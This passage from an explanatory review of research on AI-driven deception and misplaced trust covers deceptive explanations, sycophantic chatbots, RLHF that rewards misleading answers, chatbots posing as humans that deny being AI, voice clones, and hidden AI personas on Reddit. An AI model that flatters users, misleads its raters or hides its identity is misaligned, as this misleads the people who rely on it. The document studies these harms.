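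Participants also only rated the answers and didn't have to act on them. An average of 4.5 is half a point above the middle of the scale, so they were lukewarm about right and wrong answers alike. In the photograph experiment by Li and colleagues, inflated confidence scores greatly increased how often people switched to the AI's answer but hardly changed their trust ratings. The effect of adversarial explanations on decisions could therefore be larger or smaller than these ratings suggest.

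### Why expert-sounding text did best

The explanations varied in reasoning, evidence, tone and layout, giving 126 possible combinations. The two with the largest gaps, 0.91 and 0.86, both used citations and statistics in a neutral tone. Citations raised trust in nearly every subject, while flattering and emotional explanations generally did worse than neutral ones. Fan and colleagues conclude that adversarial explanations work best when they look like expert communication.

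Readers who can't judge a claim may fall back on signs of expertise. A reference suggests that someone has looked the matter up, but a language model can write one as easily as any other sentence. Praise, on the other hand, may make readers wonder why someone is trying to please them.

The exact ranking is less reliable than the general pattern. Each of the 205 people rated 30 wrong answers, so each combination received only about 49 ratings, and some probably reached the top partly by luck. A neutral tone isn't enough by itself, since it also appears among the ten least effective combinations, all of which used equations or proofs.

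The subject mattered at least as much as the style.

| Subject | Trust in right answers | Trust in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, medicine and health | 4.76 | 5.10 |
| Business and management | 4.56 | 5.07 |
| Mathematics and logic | 4.98 | 3.95 |
| Social sciences and law | 5.04 | 3.92 |
| Politics and history | 5.00 | 3.71 |

In medicine and business, people trusted wrong answers more than right ones, possibly because exam writers choose wrong options that tempt people who half know the subject, and a confident explanation then persuades them. In mathematics, a careful reader can find the faulty step without outside knowledge. Trust also depended on the difficulty of the question. On easy questions, it fell from 4.98 for right answers to 3.69 for wrong ones, but on hard questions it was slightly higher for wrong answers. An attacker would be most effective where the victim can't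 check the answer, which is also where people most want help.

Fan and colleagues list people with high initial trust in AI among the most vulnerable, along with younger and less educated people. High-trust people trusted both right and wrong answers more than sceptics did, but they also distinguished better between the two. Their trust averaged 5.78 for right answers and 4.61 for wrong ones, the largest drop of any group sorted by initial trust. People aged 18 to 24 are more clearly vulnerable, since their trust was only 0.14 points lower for wrong answers than for right ones.

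### What an explanation adds to a wrong verdict

Every answer in that experiment came with some kind of explanation, so it can't show how people would have reacted to the answer alone. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) compared answers with and without explanations in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*. They asked 589 people to rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), showed them an AI system's verdict on each, and let them revise their ratings. About half the participants saw only "This is true" or "This is false". The others also saw a reason written by GPT-3. About half the verdicts were deliberately wrong.

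One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, an American reproductive health organisation, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation called the headline true and described a nationwide bus tour to promote a campaign called "Abortion Without Apology". The tour sounds like supporting evidence, although the explanation never mentions the supposed event.

According to an earlier version of *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), a wrong AI verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points. Adding an explanation raised it by a further 0.32, so the verdict accounted for about two-thirds of the total increase. Wrong verdicts also lowered belief in true headlines, and explanations lowered it further.

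The researchers also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. They suggest that falsehoods may persuade because they are novel or emotional. A simpler possibility is that ratings had further to move when the explanation was deceptive. Someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can go up by one point if the AI system is honest and down by three if it lies. An honest explanation often tells people what they already think, so a small change doesn't mean that it was unconvincing.

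Some of the obvious defences didn't work. People who did well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which uses puzzles with tempting wrong answers, were not significantly better protected. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline believed false ones slightly more after a deceptive explanation. Feeling knowledgeable about a topic is different from knowing the fact that exposes a particular error, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict Fan and colleagues, whose participants were far more discerning when they used their own knowledge.

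Poor logic weakened the deception. People believed false headlines about 0.35 points less when the stated reason didn't support the verdict. An attacker can respond by checking the logic first, and current models write much more logical arguments than GPT-3.

### Trust in a chatbot that takes your side

While deceptive explanations mislead people about outside facts, sycophantic chatbots, which flatter and agree with the user, can mislead people about themselves. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When given 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time on average.

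Cheng and colleagues (2025 preprint) then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. The researchers gave the chatbot hidden instructions to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the reverse. The table shows how people who used the approving chatbot differed afterwards from those who used the disapproving one.

| Outcome | Scale | Difference with the approving chatbot |
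|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 1–7 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 1–7 | −0.49 |
| Trust in the chatbot's ability | 0–7 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the chatbot's integrity | 0–7 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | 1–7 | +0.61 |

Trust was modestly higher, by 8% to 9% of the other group's average, and the intention to return was 13% higher. When participants in experiments with imagined disputes wrote to the other person, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after an approving one.

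People trusted the approving chatbot more than the disapproving one because they preferred its answer. This trust was misplaced, even though nobody can say who was right in the 800 private quarrels. The approving chatbot would have sided with the user whatever the user had done, and the disapproving one would have sided against them, so neither answer carried any information about who was right. Participants often described the sycophantic chatbots as "objective" or "fair".

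In another experiment, 801 people read the same replies, attributed either to a person or to AI. They trusted the supposed AI less, by 0.56 points for ability and 1.09 for integrity, but sycophantic replies affected their judgement of the dispute about as much from either source. Lower trust also didn't reduce the influence of the labelled policy messages in Gallegos and colleagues' study.

### Whether praise wins trust or criticism loses it

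Cheng and colleagues didn't test a neutral chatbot, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Their results therefore can't show whether agreement raised trust or disagreement lowered it. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested an ordinary chatbot as well. They left one version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini as it was and instructed three others either to put accuracy first, to agree gently or to agree with almost anything. In one experiment, 200 people each talked to one version about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard.

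People trusted the accuracy-first version less than the ordinary chatbot (3.73 versus 4.26 out of 5). They were also less satisfied with it and found it less respectful, although it had been instructed to be polite. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly differently from the ordinary one. With about 50 people per version, the experiment could have missed a small advantage for flattery, but it found no sign of a large one.

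The researchers also ran tests without human participants, including one in which a simulated user kept pushing the chatbot towards a wrong answer.

| Version | Right answers after pressure | Discussions that changed the person's opinion | Discussions that lowered their confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | 36.1% | 13.9% |
| Ordinary | 59.6% | 37.7% | 3.6% |
| Gently sycophantic | 44.7% | 35.7% | 7.0% |
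| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 38.9% | 9.7% |

All four versions scored about the same on a general knowledge test without pressure, but the accuracy-first version gave in less often under pressure. The ordinary chatbot was already fairly sycophantic, which may be why extra flattery didn't raise trust. Together, the two studies suggest that disagreeing with users lowers their trust in a chatbot more than extra praise raises it.

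Participants had little chance to see the large gap between trust and accuracy, because they discussed opinions, and the strongly sycophantic version's accuracy fell sharply in a separate test on facts. Distrusting the accuracy-first version was a mistake if they meant to ask it factual questions later, but it might have been a fair judgement of an unhelpful debating partner. The lower trust also didn't detectably reduce that version's influence, since people changed their opinions about equally often with all four versions.

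### Flattery as a tone and as agreement

Flattery did poorly in Fan and colleagues' experiment, but Cheng and colleagues found that sycophancy raised trust. The two experiments tested different things. Fan and colleagues tested a flattering tone. One example began "Great question! You are absolutely right to consider this" and went on to recommend an investment. The exam questions had nothing to do with the participant, who hadn't stated an opinion for the AI system to agree with. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot took the user's side in a quarrel that mattered to them.

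Cheng and colleagues' data support this distinction. In one experiment, they varied tone separately from agreement, so that some replies sounded like a close friend and others like a machine. Agreement affected whether people thought they were in the right and whether they wanted to make amends, but tone had no significant effect on either. An approving chatbot doesn't need to sound warm, and a neutral endorsement may be more convincing because it seems impartial. In the experiment that varied the stated source, sycophantic advice had more influence on people who saw the adviser as objective.

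Yazan and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile with the other findings, because a gushing tone made people more likely to choose the chatbot's wrong answers. Their experiment measured which answers people chose, while Fan and colleagues asked for trust ratings, so people may trust a gushing answer less and still choose it. The evidence for this explanation is thin, because Yazan and colleagues' effect was only moderately significant and no experiment has measured both outcomes for the same flattering text.

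### Warmer models that make more mistakes

Companies often train chatbots to sound warm because many people like it. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested how this affects the chatbots' answers. They took real chatbot conversations, had each reply rewritten in a warmer style with the same content, and trained five models on the rewritten conversations. The models then answered questions on medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

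The warm models gave wrong answers more often, by 7.43 percentage points on average. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points.) The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question, and to 11.9 points when the user said they were sad. In one example, a user who felt down and thought the Earth was flat got sympathy and agreement from a warm model and a correction from the original model.

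Any training can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so warmth is the likely cause of the warm models' higher error rates. The researchers suggest that warm language and reluctance to contradict go together in human writing, so a model that learns one picks up the other.

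This experiment tested models and not people, so it says nothing directly about trust. But if warmth also makes people more willing to accept wrong answers, as Yazan and colleagues found, the two effects multiply:

wrong answers accepted = share of answers that are wrong × share of wrong answers that people accept

Suppose a chatbot is wrong 20% of the time and people accept 40% of its wrong answers, so they accept a wrong answer on 8% of questions. If a warmer version is wrong 27.4% of the time and doubles the odds that people accept a wrong answer, they accept about 57% of its wrong answers, and so accept a wrong answer on almost 16% of questions. The starting figures are invented and the two effects come from different studies, but together they would nearly double the number of wrong answers people accept, even if no one intended to deceive them.

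### Persuasive errors without an attacker

Steyvers and colleagues suspected that training on human ratings rewards text that is too convincing. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, adjusts a model to produce more of the replies that people approve of. Raters can't reward accuracy as such, only what looks accurate to them. If a model gives right answers with probability p, and raters approve of a share H of its right answers and a share F of its wrong ones, then:

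approval = p × H + (1 − p) × F

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and raters approve of 90% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. Its approval rate is 74%. Training can raise this to 84% by making the model right 85% of the time, or by leaving accuracy at 60% and making the wrong answers convincing enough that raters approve of 75% of them. The approval rate alone doesn't distinguish the two. When raters are rushed or the questions are hard, making answers more convincing may well be easier than making them more accurate.

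*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) is the best-known attempt to demonstrate this. The researchers hired people to judge a model's answers to reading comprehension and programming questions, before and after the model was trained on human approval. To make the comparison fair, they used only questions that both versions had got wrong. People accepted the trained model's wrong answers more often, by 24.1% for the reading questions and 18.3% for the programs.

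The result now looks doubtful. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy for a model to game. They fixed the bugs and reran only one of the experiments, but found no evidence there for the original claims. The incentive doesn't depend on this study, but the two percentages are no longer good evidence of how far ordinary training misleads people.

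Later evidence supports parts of the argument. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after approval training, more than 80% of a model's replies got the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. Four kinds of misleading language also became more common on the Marketplace benchmark: empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to give a false impression). These results show a change in what the model wrote, but not that readers believed it.

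In Naveed and Fain's study, people were less satisfied with the version that stood by its right answers, so a developer who trained on those ratings would train that behavior out. Their participants were discussing opinions, though, and raters who check facts against a reliable source would give different ratings. The evidence therefore supports the claim that training on approval can reward agreeable and slippery text. No one has measured how often it leads models now on the market to make errors that fool people.

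### Persuasion and misplaced trust

AI can also change people's minds by arguing openly. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, found that conversations with an AI system led to a lasting drop in people's belief in conspiracy theories.

Persuasion like this doesn't show that people trust AI too much. A person may change their mind because the AI system gave them a good argument or a fact they hadn't known, which is what ought to happen. A source they distrust may also persuade them, as happened with Cheng and colleagues' participants. People trust an AI system too much only when they believe or follow it more than its accuracy warrants, and questions of economic policy opinion usually have no right answer against which to measure accuracy.

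To test whether people can tell when an AI system is right, a researcher would have the same system argue for true claims and for false ones, and compare how far people move. People who move 20 points towards the true claims and 5 towards the false ones are persuadable but discerning, while people who move 20 points towards both are following the system whether or not it is right. The index fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues came close to this design, and its chatbot pulled people towards the worse fund at least as strongly as towards the better one.

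## Cloned voices and hidden AI identities

In the index fund experiment, participants knew that a chatbot was advising them and could have been wary of it for that reason. Hiding the AI removes that chance, because the target thinks they are dealing with a daughter, a new friend or a reporter.

These deceptions usually follow the same steps. The target first accepts an identity, which may be familiar (a relative's voice) or merely credible (a bank or a journalist). The supposed person then makes a request that such a person might plausibly make. Urgency or affection discourages the target from pausing, and they act without an independent check, such as calling the relative's usual number. Each step depends on the one before, so the shares multiply:

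share of targets who act = share who accept the identity × share of those who find the request plausible × share of those who act without checking

With hypothetical values of 80%, 50% and 10%, only 4% of targets would act. That can still be profitable if each call or message costs almost nothing.

### Knowing a voice and spotting a clone

Cloning mainly affects the first step. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 Americans from only two recordings each. They then ran two tests with separate groups of listeners.

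In the identity test, 304 people heard two clips with different words and said whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody told them that some of the voices might be AI-generated.

| Pair of clips | "Same person" answers (median listener) |
|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one person | 100% |
| A real recording and that person's clone | 83% |
| Real recordings of two people with similar voices | 11% |

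Listeners mistook a clone for the person it copied about 80% of the time. They rarely confused two real people, even though the researchers had paired each speaker with the most similar voice in the collection. An impostor who only sounded like the victim's relative would be far less likely to fool the victim than one using a clone.

In the naturalness test, 300 people heard one clip at a time and said whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, which gives a d′ of about 0.7. Lavan and colleagues' listeners did worse, but the clones they heard were made from much more speech from each person.

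Listeners judged whose voice they heard in the first test, and whether a human produced it in the second. A satnav that speaks in a film star's voice would pass the first test and fail the second, because drivers recognise the star and know it's a machine. Calling a clone "the same person" isn't clearly a mistake, since the clone is a copy of that person's voice and the listeners didn't know that AI was a possibility. Because different people took the two tests, the results can't be combined to estimate how many listeners would both recognise the voice and believe it was human.

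A scam caller needs the target to do both, but the second is easy if the target never considers that the voice might be AI-generated. Listeners in the naturalness test knew that some voices were AI-generated and had heard two examples of each kind. Someone who answers a call from what sounds like a crying grandson has had no such preparation, so the 60.8% probably overstates how often people would spot a clone on the phone. But the listeners didn't know the speakers, and a grandmother may notice a phrase or rhythm that doesn't sound like her grandson.

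Impostors seem to do best with short, scripted messages. In a small follow-up with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 56.7% for scripted clips and 76.7% for unscripted ones. The unscripted clips also tended to be longer, so either length or scripting could explain the difference.

Barrington and colleagues recount that in January 2024, an estimated tens of thousands of Democratic voters heard a cloned President Biden tell them not to vote in New Hampshire's primary. The scripted robocall lasted 40 seconds, and the man who made the audio received $150. The case shows how cheaply someone can impersonate a famous person at scale, but not how many voters believed the message or stayed home.

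### What the fraud figures count

Official figures show that impersonation fraud is common and costly, but they don't reliably show how much of it involves AI. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers about a million complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, with total losses of $20.9 billion. Of these complaints, 22,364 mentioned AI. The table shows five kinds of fraud in which criminals often pose as someone else. In business email compromise, for example, they may pose as an executive or supplier to redirect a company's payments.

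| Type of fraud | All reported losses | Losses in complaints that mention AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Tech or customer support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
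| All crime types | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

The last column isn't the share of losses that AI caused. It leaves out losses where victims never realised they were talking to a machine, which understates AI's role, but it could overstate that role by counting complaints about fake "AI trading" schemes in which the criminals used no AI. The FBI argues that the gap between the two investment figures shows that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That is one possible reason, but the gap would also exist if most investment fraud didn't use AI.

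Distress scams, in which a caller may use a cloned voice to pose as a relative in trouble, account for just over $5 million of the reported losses. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, it would be small compared with the losses to investment fraud.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026) received more than a million reports of imposter scams in 2025, with losses of $3.5 billion, up nearly 20% in a year. People posing as businesses took nearly $1 billion of that, and people posing as government officials took about $920 million. The FTC's announcement doesn't separate scams that used AI from those that didn't. Adding the FTC's total to the FBI's could count some losses twice, since a victim can report the same loss to both agencies.

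### A week with an undisclosed AI partner

Romance scams depend on affection more than urgency. In "romance-baiting", the scammer befriends or courts someone by text for weeks, then steers them towards a fake cryptocurrency investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in these operations, many of them trafficking victims forced to do so. In one operation with about 300 staff, 87% worked on finding targets and building trust. All 34 people interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT daily, for instance to translate messages or draft replies. None described a scam run entirely by AI, partly because forced labour still cost less.

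The researchers ran a week-long experiment to find out whether AI could build trust alone. Participants thought the study was about how people form relationships online. They exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each, without knowing that one was an AI system. The human partners had six hours of training, and both kinds of partner followed a similar seven-day plan based on real scams but kept the conversations platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

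Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished. They trusted the AI partner more overall (p = 0.007), a gap of roughly 0.6 standard deviations of the individual differences. The gap was clearest for emotional trust and feelings of connection. Participants also rated the AI as more reliable, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. They sent the AI 70% to 80% of their messages, and one called its company "almost addictive".

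About ten of the 22 participants (46%) complied with the AI's request, and about four (18%) complied with the human's. Gressel and colleagues call this difference significant, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the trust result. Because the same people answered both requests, the difference would pass the usual statistical threshold only if everyone who complied with the human also complied with the AI. The requests also differed. The AI recommended a productivity app that it had already mentioned on the fifth day, while the human partners recommended a puzzle app.

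Both partners also introduced themselves as part of the study team, so installing the app may have felt like cooperating with the research. The 46% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many strangers would comply, let alone send money. The human partners were university staff or students chatting as part of their normal duties, not experienced scammers. The experiment is decent evidence that a 2025 model could win as much affection as an ordinary person making a moderate effort, but much weaker evidence that AI would outperform scammers.

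Some of the study's participants briefly wondered whether the AI partner was human, usually because it knew so much, but nearly all of them decided it was. When it forgot someone's name, they accepted an excuse about being forgetful. But once the researchers revealed that one of the two partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants picked the right one.

Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, with participants reinterpreting oddities they had earlier explained away. Participants also faced a much easier question by then, since they had to choose the more machine-like of two partners rather than wonder, unprompted, whether a friend was a machine. Either way, the conversations contained enough clues to identify the AI, but participants made little use of them until someone told them to look.

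Asking the partner directly offered no protection. The researchers asked three commercial models, all instructed to play a human, five blunt questions such as "Are you a bot?" None admitted to being AI in 300 attempts. Newer models may behave differently, but asking them still wouldn't be an independent check, because the answer would come from the party under suspicion.

Automatic filters were little better. Three moderation tools flagged between 1.6% and 18.8% of 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations, and the messages that triggered the flags were all innocuous. One of the tools caught 97.6% of simulated tax scams, which contain threats and demands, while the trust-building part of a romance scam consists mostly of kind messages.

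### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested hidden AI on people who, unlike Gressel and colleagues' participants, hadn't agreed to be in a study. From late 2024 to early 2025, their AI accounts posted more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite counterarguments and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. Some claimed an identity that gave weight to the argument, such as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some comments, another model first guessed the poster's age, gender and politics from their earlier posts.

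The researchers reported in a draft that the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human comments. But ordinary users choose which posts to answer and often aren't trying to win a delta, so the human rate doesn't measure what motivated people could achieve. None of the AI comments carried a label, so the experiment didn't measure how much the concealment contributed. The policy experiment by Gallegos and colleagues suggests that good arguments might have earned many of the deltas even with a label. A reader who knew that AI had written the invented life stories, though, would have no reason to count them as testimony.

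The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and complained to the university. Their rules banned undisclosed AI, the users hadn't consented, and some accounts had used invented trauma to influence people discussing painful subjects. The researchers replied that they had checked each comment for harm before posting it, and that asking for consent would have made a realistic test impossible. The university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

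The objections limit the experiment's scientific use as well as its legitimacy. Other researchers have no published paper to examine, and few ethics boards would approve a repeat. The experiment's researchers did have a point about realism. Gressel and colleagues obtained consent and told participants the truth afterwards, but their participants met both partners through a university study, which gave them a reason for trust that a scammer's targets don't have.

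### Journalists who didn't exist

A false identity can also deceive editors, whose publications then lend it credibility. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes an Iranian campaign that the company named "Bogus Bylines". The operators used ChatGPT to help run the personas of seven invented Western journalists, who had nearly 100 articles between them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that about a dozen outlets published or republished the articles. The operators' AI-written comments on social media seemed to attract little attention.

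The campaign therefore got its articles published, but there is little sign that they influenced readers. Each article appeared because an editor accepted the writer or copied another outlet that had, which isn't evidence that readers believed it or even that many people read it.

The articles may still have had an effect, even though the comments drew a weak response. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that OpenAI found that, among the Russian and Iranian efforts, those aimed at established outlets seemed to reach more people than those based on fake social media accounts. The operators also claimed in reports to their superiors that a member of the European Parliament had responded, but they had a reason to exaggerate.

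Fake organisations can serve the same purpose as fake journalists. In August 2026, OpenAI banned accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, which calls itself an "expert community" based in Israel. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI considers the institute the core of a Russian influence operation and says it misattributed academic research.

The Russian campaign that OpenAI exposed in October also had a research centre that claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Antoniuk writes that Russian operatives appeared to control it through an invented person, and that the local staff seemed not to know whom they were working for. Those employees did much of the published research without AI. AI labels would not have helped readers judge that work, and even an expert at spotting machine-written text would have judged it human-written. Readers would have had to find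 out who was running the centre to discover the deception.

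## How suspicion can be exploited

Some people gain when others refuse to believe something true. For example, a politician who wants voters to ignore a real recording can claim that someone faked it. By contrast, a cloned voice or an invented journalist is useful only if people believe something false.

### The liar's dividend

The liar's dividend is the benefit a person gains by dismissing true evidence as fake. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar’s Dividend*, credit the term to Chesney and Citron, who used it in 2019. The idea is that once people know about convincing fakes, it becomes more believable to call a real recording one of them. How far a video should persuade a viewer depends on how easily it could exist without the event:

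chance that the event happened = (p × V) / (p × V + (1 − p) × K)

Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 20% chance that an event happened, then sees a video of it. Suppose also that such a video had a 50% chance of appearing if the event happened. If convincing fakes are rare, and the video had only a 0.5% chance of appearing if the event didn't happen, seeing it raises the probability of the event to 96%. If fakes are common enough to make that 0.5% chance 10% instead, the probability rises to only 56%. Some extra doubt is therefore reasonable when fakes are more common. A liar exploits this by suggesting that a video could easily have been faked when they know it is real.

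Schiff and colleagues tested such denials in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Participants read or watched a report of embarrassing remarks by a real politician who is now out of office. In most of the experiments, the politician then either said nothing or claimed the report was misinformation. One version of the claim stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents. Two experiments compared text with video. The table shows how much each claim raised support for the politician compared with silence, in standard deviations.

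| Claim | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth is hard to know | 0.19 | 0.24 | Not significant | Not significant |
| Opponents are to blame | 0.15 | 0.21 | Not significant | 0.14 |

In the 2021 text groups, about 44% of people said they wouldn't support a politician who stayed silent, compared with 32% to 34% when the politician claimed misinformation. Across the text experiments, claims that blamed opponents raised support by 0.28 standard deviations among supporters of the politician's own party, and by 0.17 even among the other party's supporters.

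Only the video results are about AI, because the politician called the video a deepfake (an AI-made or AI-altered recording) but called the text story "false and misleading", which politicians could say long before AI. The experiments are therefore good evidence that denial helps a politician, but weak evidence that blaming AI does. The difference in wording may also explain part of the gap between the text and video results, since accusing someone of making a deepfake is a bolder claim than denying a story.

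Silence is also a weak comparison. In another of the experiments, claiming misinformation won more support than apologising, but Schiff and colleagues describe it only as at least as effective as a simple denial. Claiming misinformation may therefore add little to a denial.

The claims may not have worked by changing what people believed. In three experiments, they had no significant effect on whether people thought the story was true. The last one used a more precise question, whether the politician "really said" the words. Among people who saw no denial, 44% believed it, compared with 36% and 35% after the two claims. Most of that shift was to the middle of the scale, not to disbelief. That may be enough for a politician, because unsure voters have less reason to punish anyone. Trust in the media didn't fall, but at most a third of participants trusted it to begin with.

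The experiments took place before tools that generate realistic video from text were widely available. The weak results for video may not hold now that viewers have seen many more convincing fakes.

### Real videos that people doubted

According to Schiff and colleagues, an allegation that a video of Gabon's president looking healthy was a deepfake helped spur a failed military coup there.

Fact-checkers can sometimes settle such doubts, as a more recent case shows. Lead Stories' *Mel Gibson Video Criticizing Gavin Newsom And Karen Bass Is NOT Fake* (2026) concerns a video of the actor attacking California's governor and the mayor of Los Angeles. The fact-checkers traced it to a podcast from the summer of 2025 and found news coverage of Gibson's remarks. Six AI-detection tools also classified the footage as not AI-generated. The podcast is the strongest evidence, because the detectors may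 share weaknesses, which would make their agreement less meaningful. Footage from an unknown bystander's phone has no such original to trace. Βλαχάκης (2026), in *«Είναι AI»* ("It's AI"), reports that people have also dismissed genuine videos in cases involving Tesla and Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu.

After riots in France in October 2026, President Emmanuel Macron accused foreign political leaders of amplifying AI-generated imagery of the unrest. He didn't say which images he meant, according to *Macron’s AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* in the newsletter Popular AI (2026). He may have been right about some of them, and it hasn't been proven that he dismissed real footage. But nobody can check a claim about unnamed images, and it can make people doubt genuine ones too.

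### Leaving the label off

AI labels can also help deceivers, because people who get used to seeing labels on AI images may take an image without one to be authentic. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested this in *Implied Authenticity Effect*, with 877 Instagram users in Germany in April 2025. Each participant judged whether the events pictured in 12 Instagram-style posts had really happened. Six of the pictures were news photographs, and six were AI-generated or AI-altered, such as one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring.

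A third of the participants saw no labels. For the others, three of the six AI pictures, chosen at random, carried a label reading either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". The table shows how their belief that the pictured events happened differed from that of the first group, on a scale from 0 (definitely didn't happen) to 1 (definitely did).

| Pictures | Change in belief |
|---|---|
| AI, labelled "AI-generated" | −0.091 |
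| AI, labelled "Misleading" | −0.093 |
| All unlabelled pictures | +0.019 |
| Unlabelled news photographs | +0.024 |
| Unlabelled AI pictures | +0.011 (not significant) |

Labels lowered belief in the labelled pictures and slightly raised belief in the unlabelled ones. The rise was about a fifth the size of the drop. Pawelczyk and colleagues compare this with earlier experiments by Pennycook and colleagues on fact-checkers' warnings, where the rise in belief in headlines without a warning was about a third the size of the drop in belief in headlines with one.

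This extra belief was justified on average, because AI made half of all the pictures but only three of the nine that people in the label group saw without a label. The labels also widened the overall gap in belief between real and AI pictures, so they improved discernment in this experiment.

Someone who doesn't label an AI picture still gains, because unlabelled AI pictures were about 0.10 points more believable than labelled ones. Nearly all of that difference came from avoiding the label's penalty, and the small remainder could be due to chance.

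The experimenters chose which pictures to label at random, but on a real platform the people who use AI to deceive will try hardest to avoid a label. Suppose that 50 of 100 posts use AI and 10 of those 50 are deceptive. If the honest creators label their 40 posts and the deceivers label none, 60 posts have no label. Only 17% of those 60 use AI, compared with 50% of all posts, so readers are right to think that a post without a label is less likely to use AI. But they would be wrong to think it is safer, because all 10 deceptive posts are among the 60, which makes 17% of unlabelled posts deceptive, compared with 10% of all posts.

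Someone could discredit a rival's real photograph by falsely labelling it as AI-generated. China's rules penalise people who mislabel human-made content as AI-generated, as well as those who remove labels. The effects of mislabelling aren't always predictable, though. In the Chinese health-post experiment that The Debrief describes, an AI label lowered belief in true posts but raised it in false ones.

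### Making a useful system look unreliable

Someone can also make people distrust a trustworthy AI system by arranging for them to see it fail. For instance, a criminal who wants bank staff to ignore a fraud detector might provoke obvious false alarms until they do.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making*, studied when such errors do the most damage. They asked 225 people to identify birds in photographs with the help of an AI system that was normally right 96% of the time. The researchers made it fail on five of the first 16 photographs by altering the images too subtly for people to notice. Some participants saw these failures on randomly chosen photographs, and others saw them on photographs that people were likely to feel sure about. The researchers predicted how sure people would feel from how much 179 people in an earlier test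 had agreed with one another.

Everyone then identified ten more birds. The AI system was right about all ten, so anyone who disagreed with it was wrong. People who had seen it fail on easy photographs agreed with it less often than those who had seen random failures (p = 0.031).

They were probably more likely to notice the errors on easy photographs. The simple trust rule described earlier shows how much this could matter. Suppose someone starts with a trust of 0.80 and counts each noticed error five times as heavily as a right answer. After the same 11 right answers and five wrong ones, their trust falls to 0.41 if they notice all five errors, but only to 0.65 if they notice two.

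The effect was small, though. The choice of photographs explained about 2% of the variation in how often people agreed with the system. The difference in reported trust was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and neither was the difference in how often people switched to the AI's answer after first disagreeing with it. Every group saw attacks, so the experiment compares two kinds of attack but doesn't show how much either one lowered reliance compared with no attack.

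Lu and colleagues then wrote a program that decides when to attack. It estimates a person's hidden level of trust from the advice they have accepted and rejected so far, looks up to two tasks ahead, and attacks if the expected payoff is worth the cost:

attacker's payoff = 0.5 × pieces of advice rejected − cost per attack × number of attacks

When attacks carried a moderate penalty, the program got a higher payoff than strategies that attacked always, never, at random or on every easy photograph. But it was tested only on simulated people, and its payoff counts every rejection as a success, even when someone correctly rejects an answer that the attack has made wrong, so a high payoff doesn't necessarily mean that people made worse decisions.

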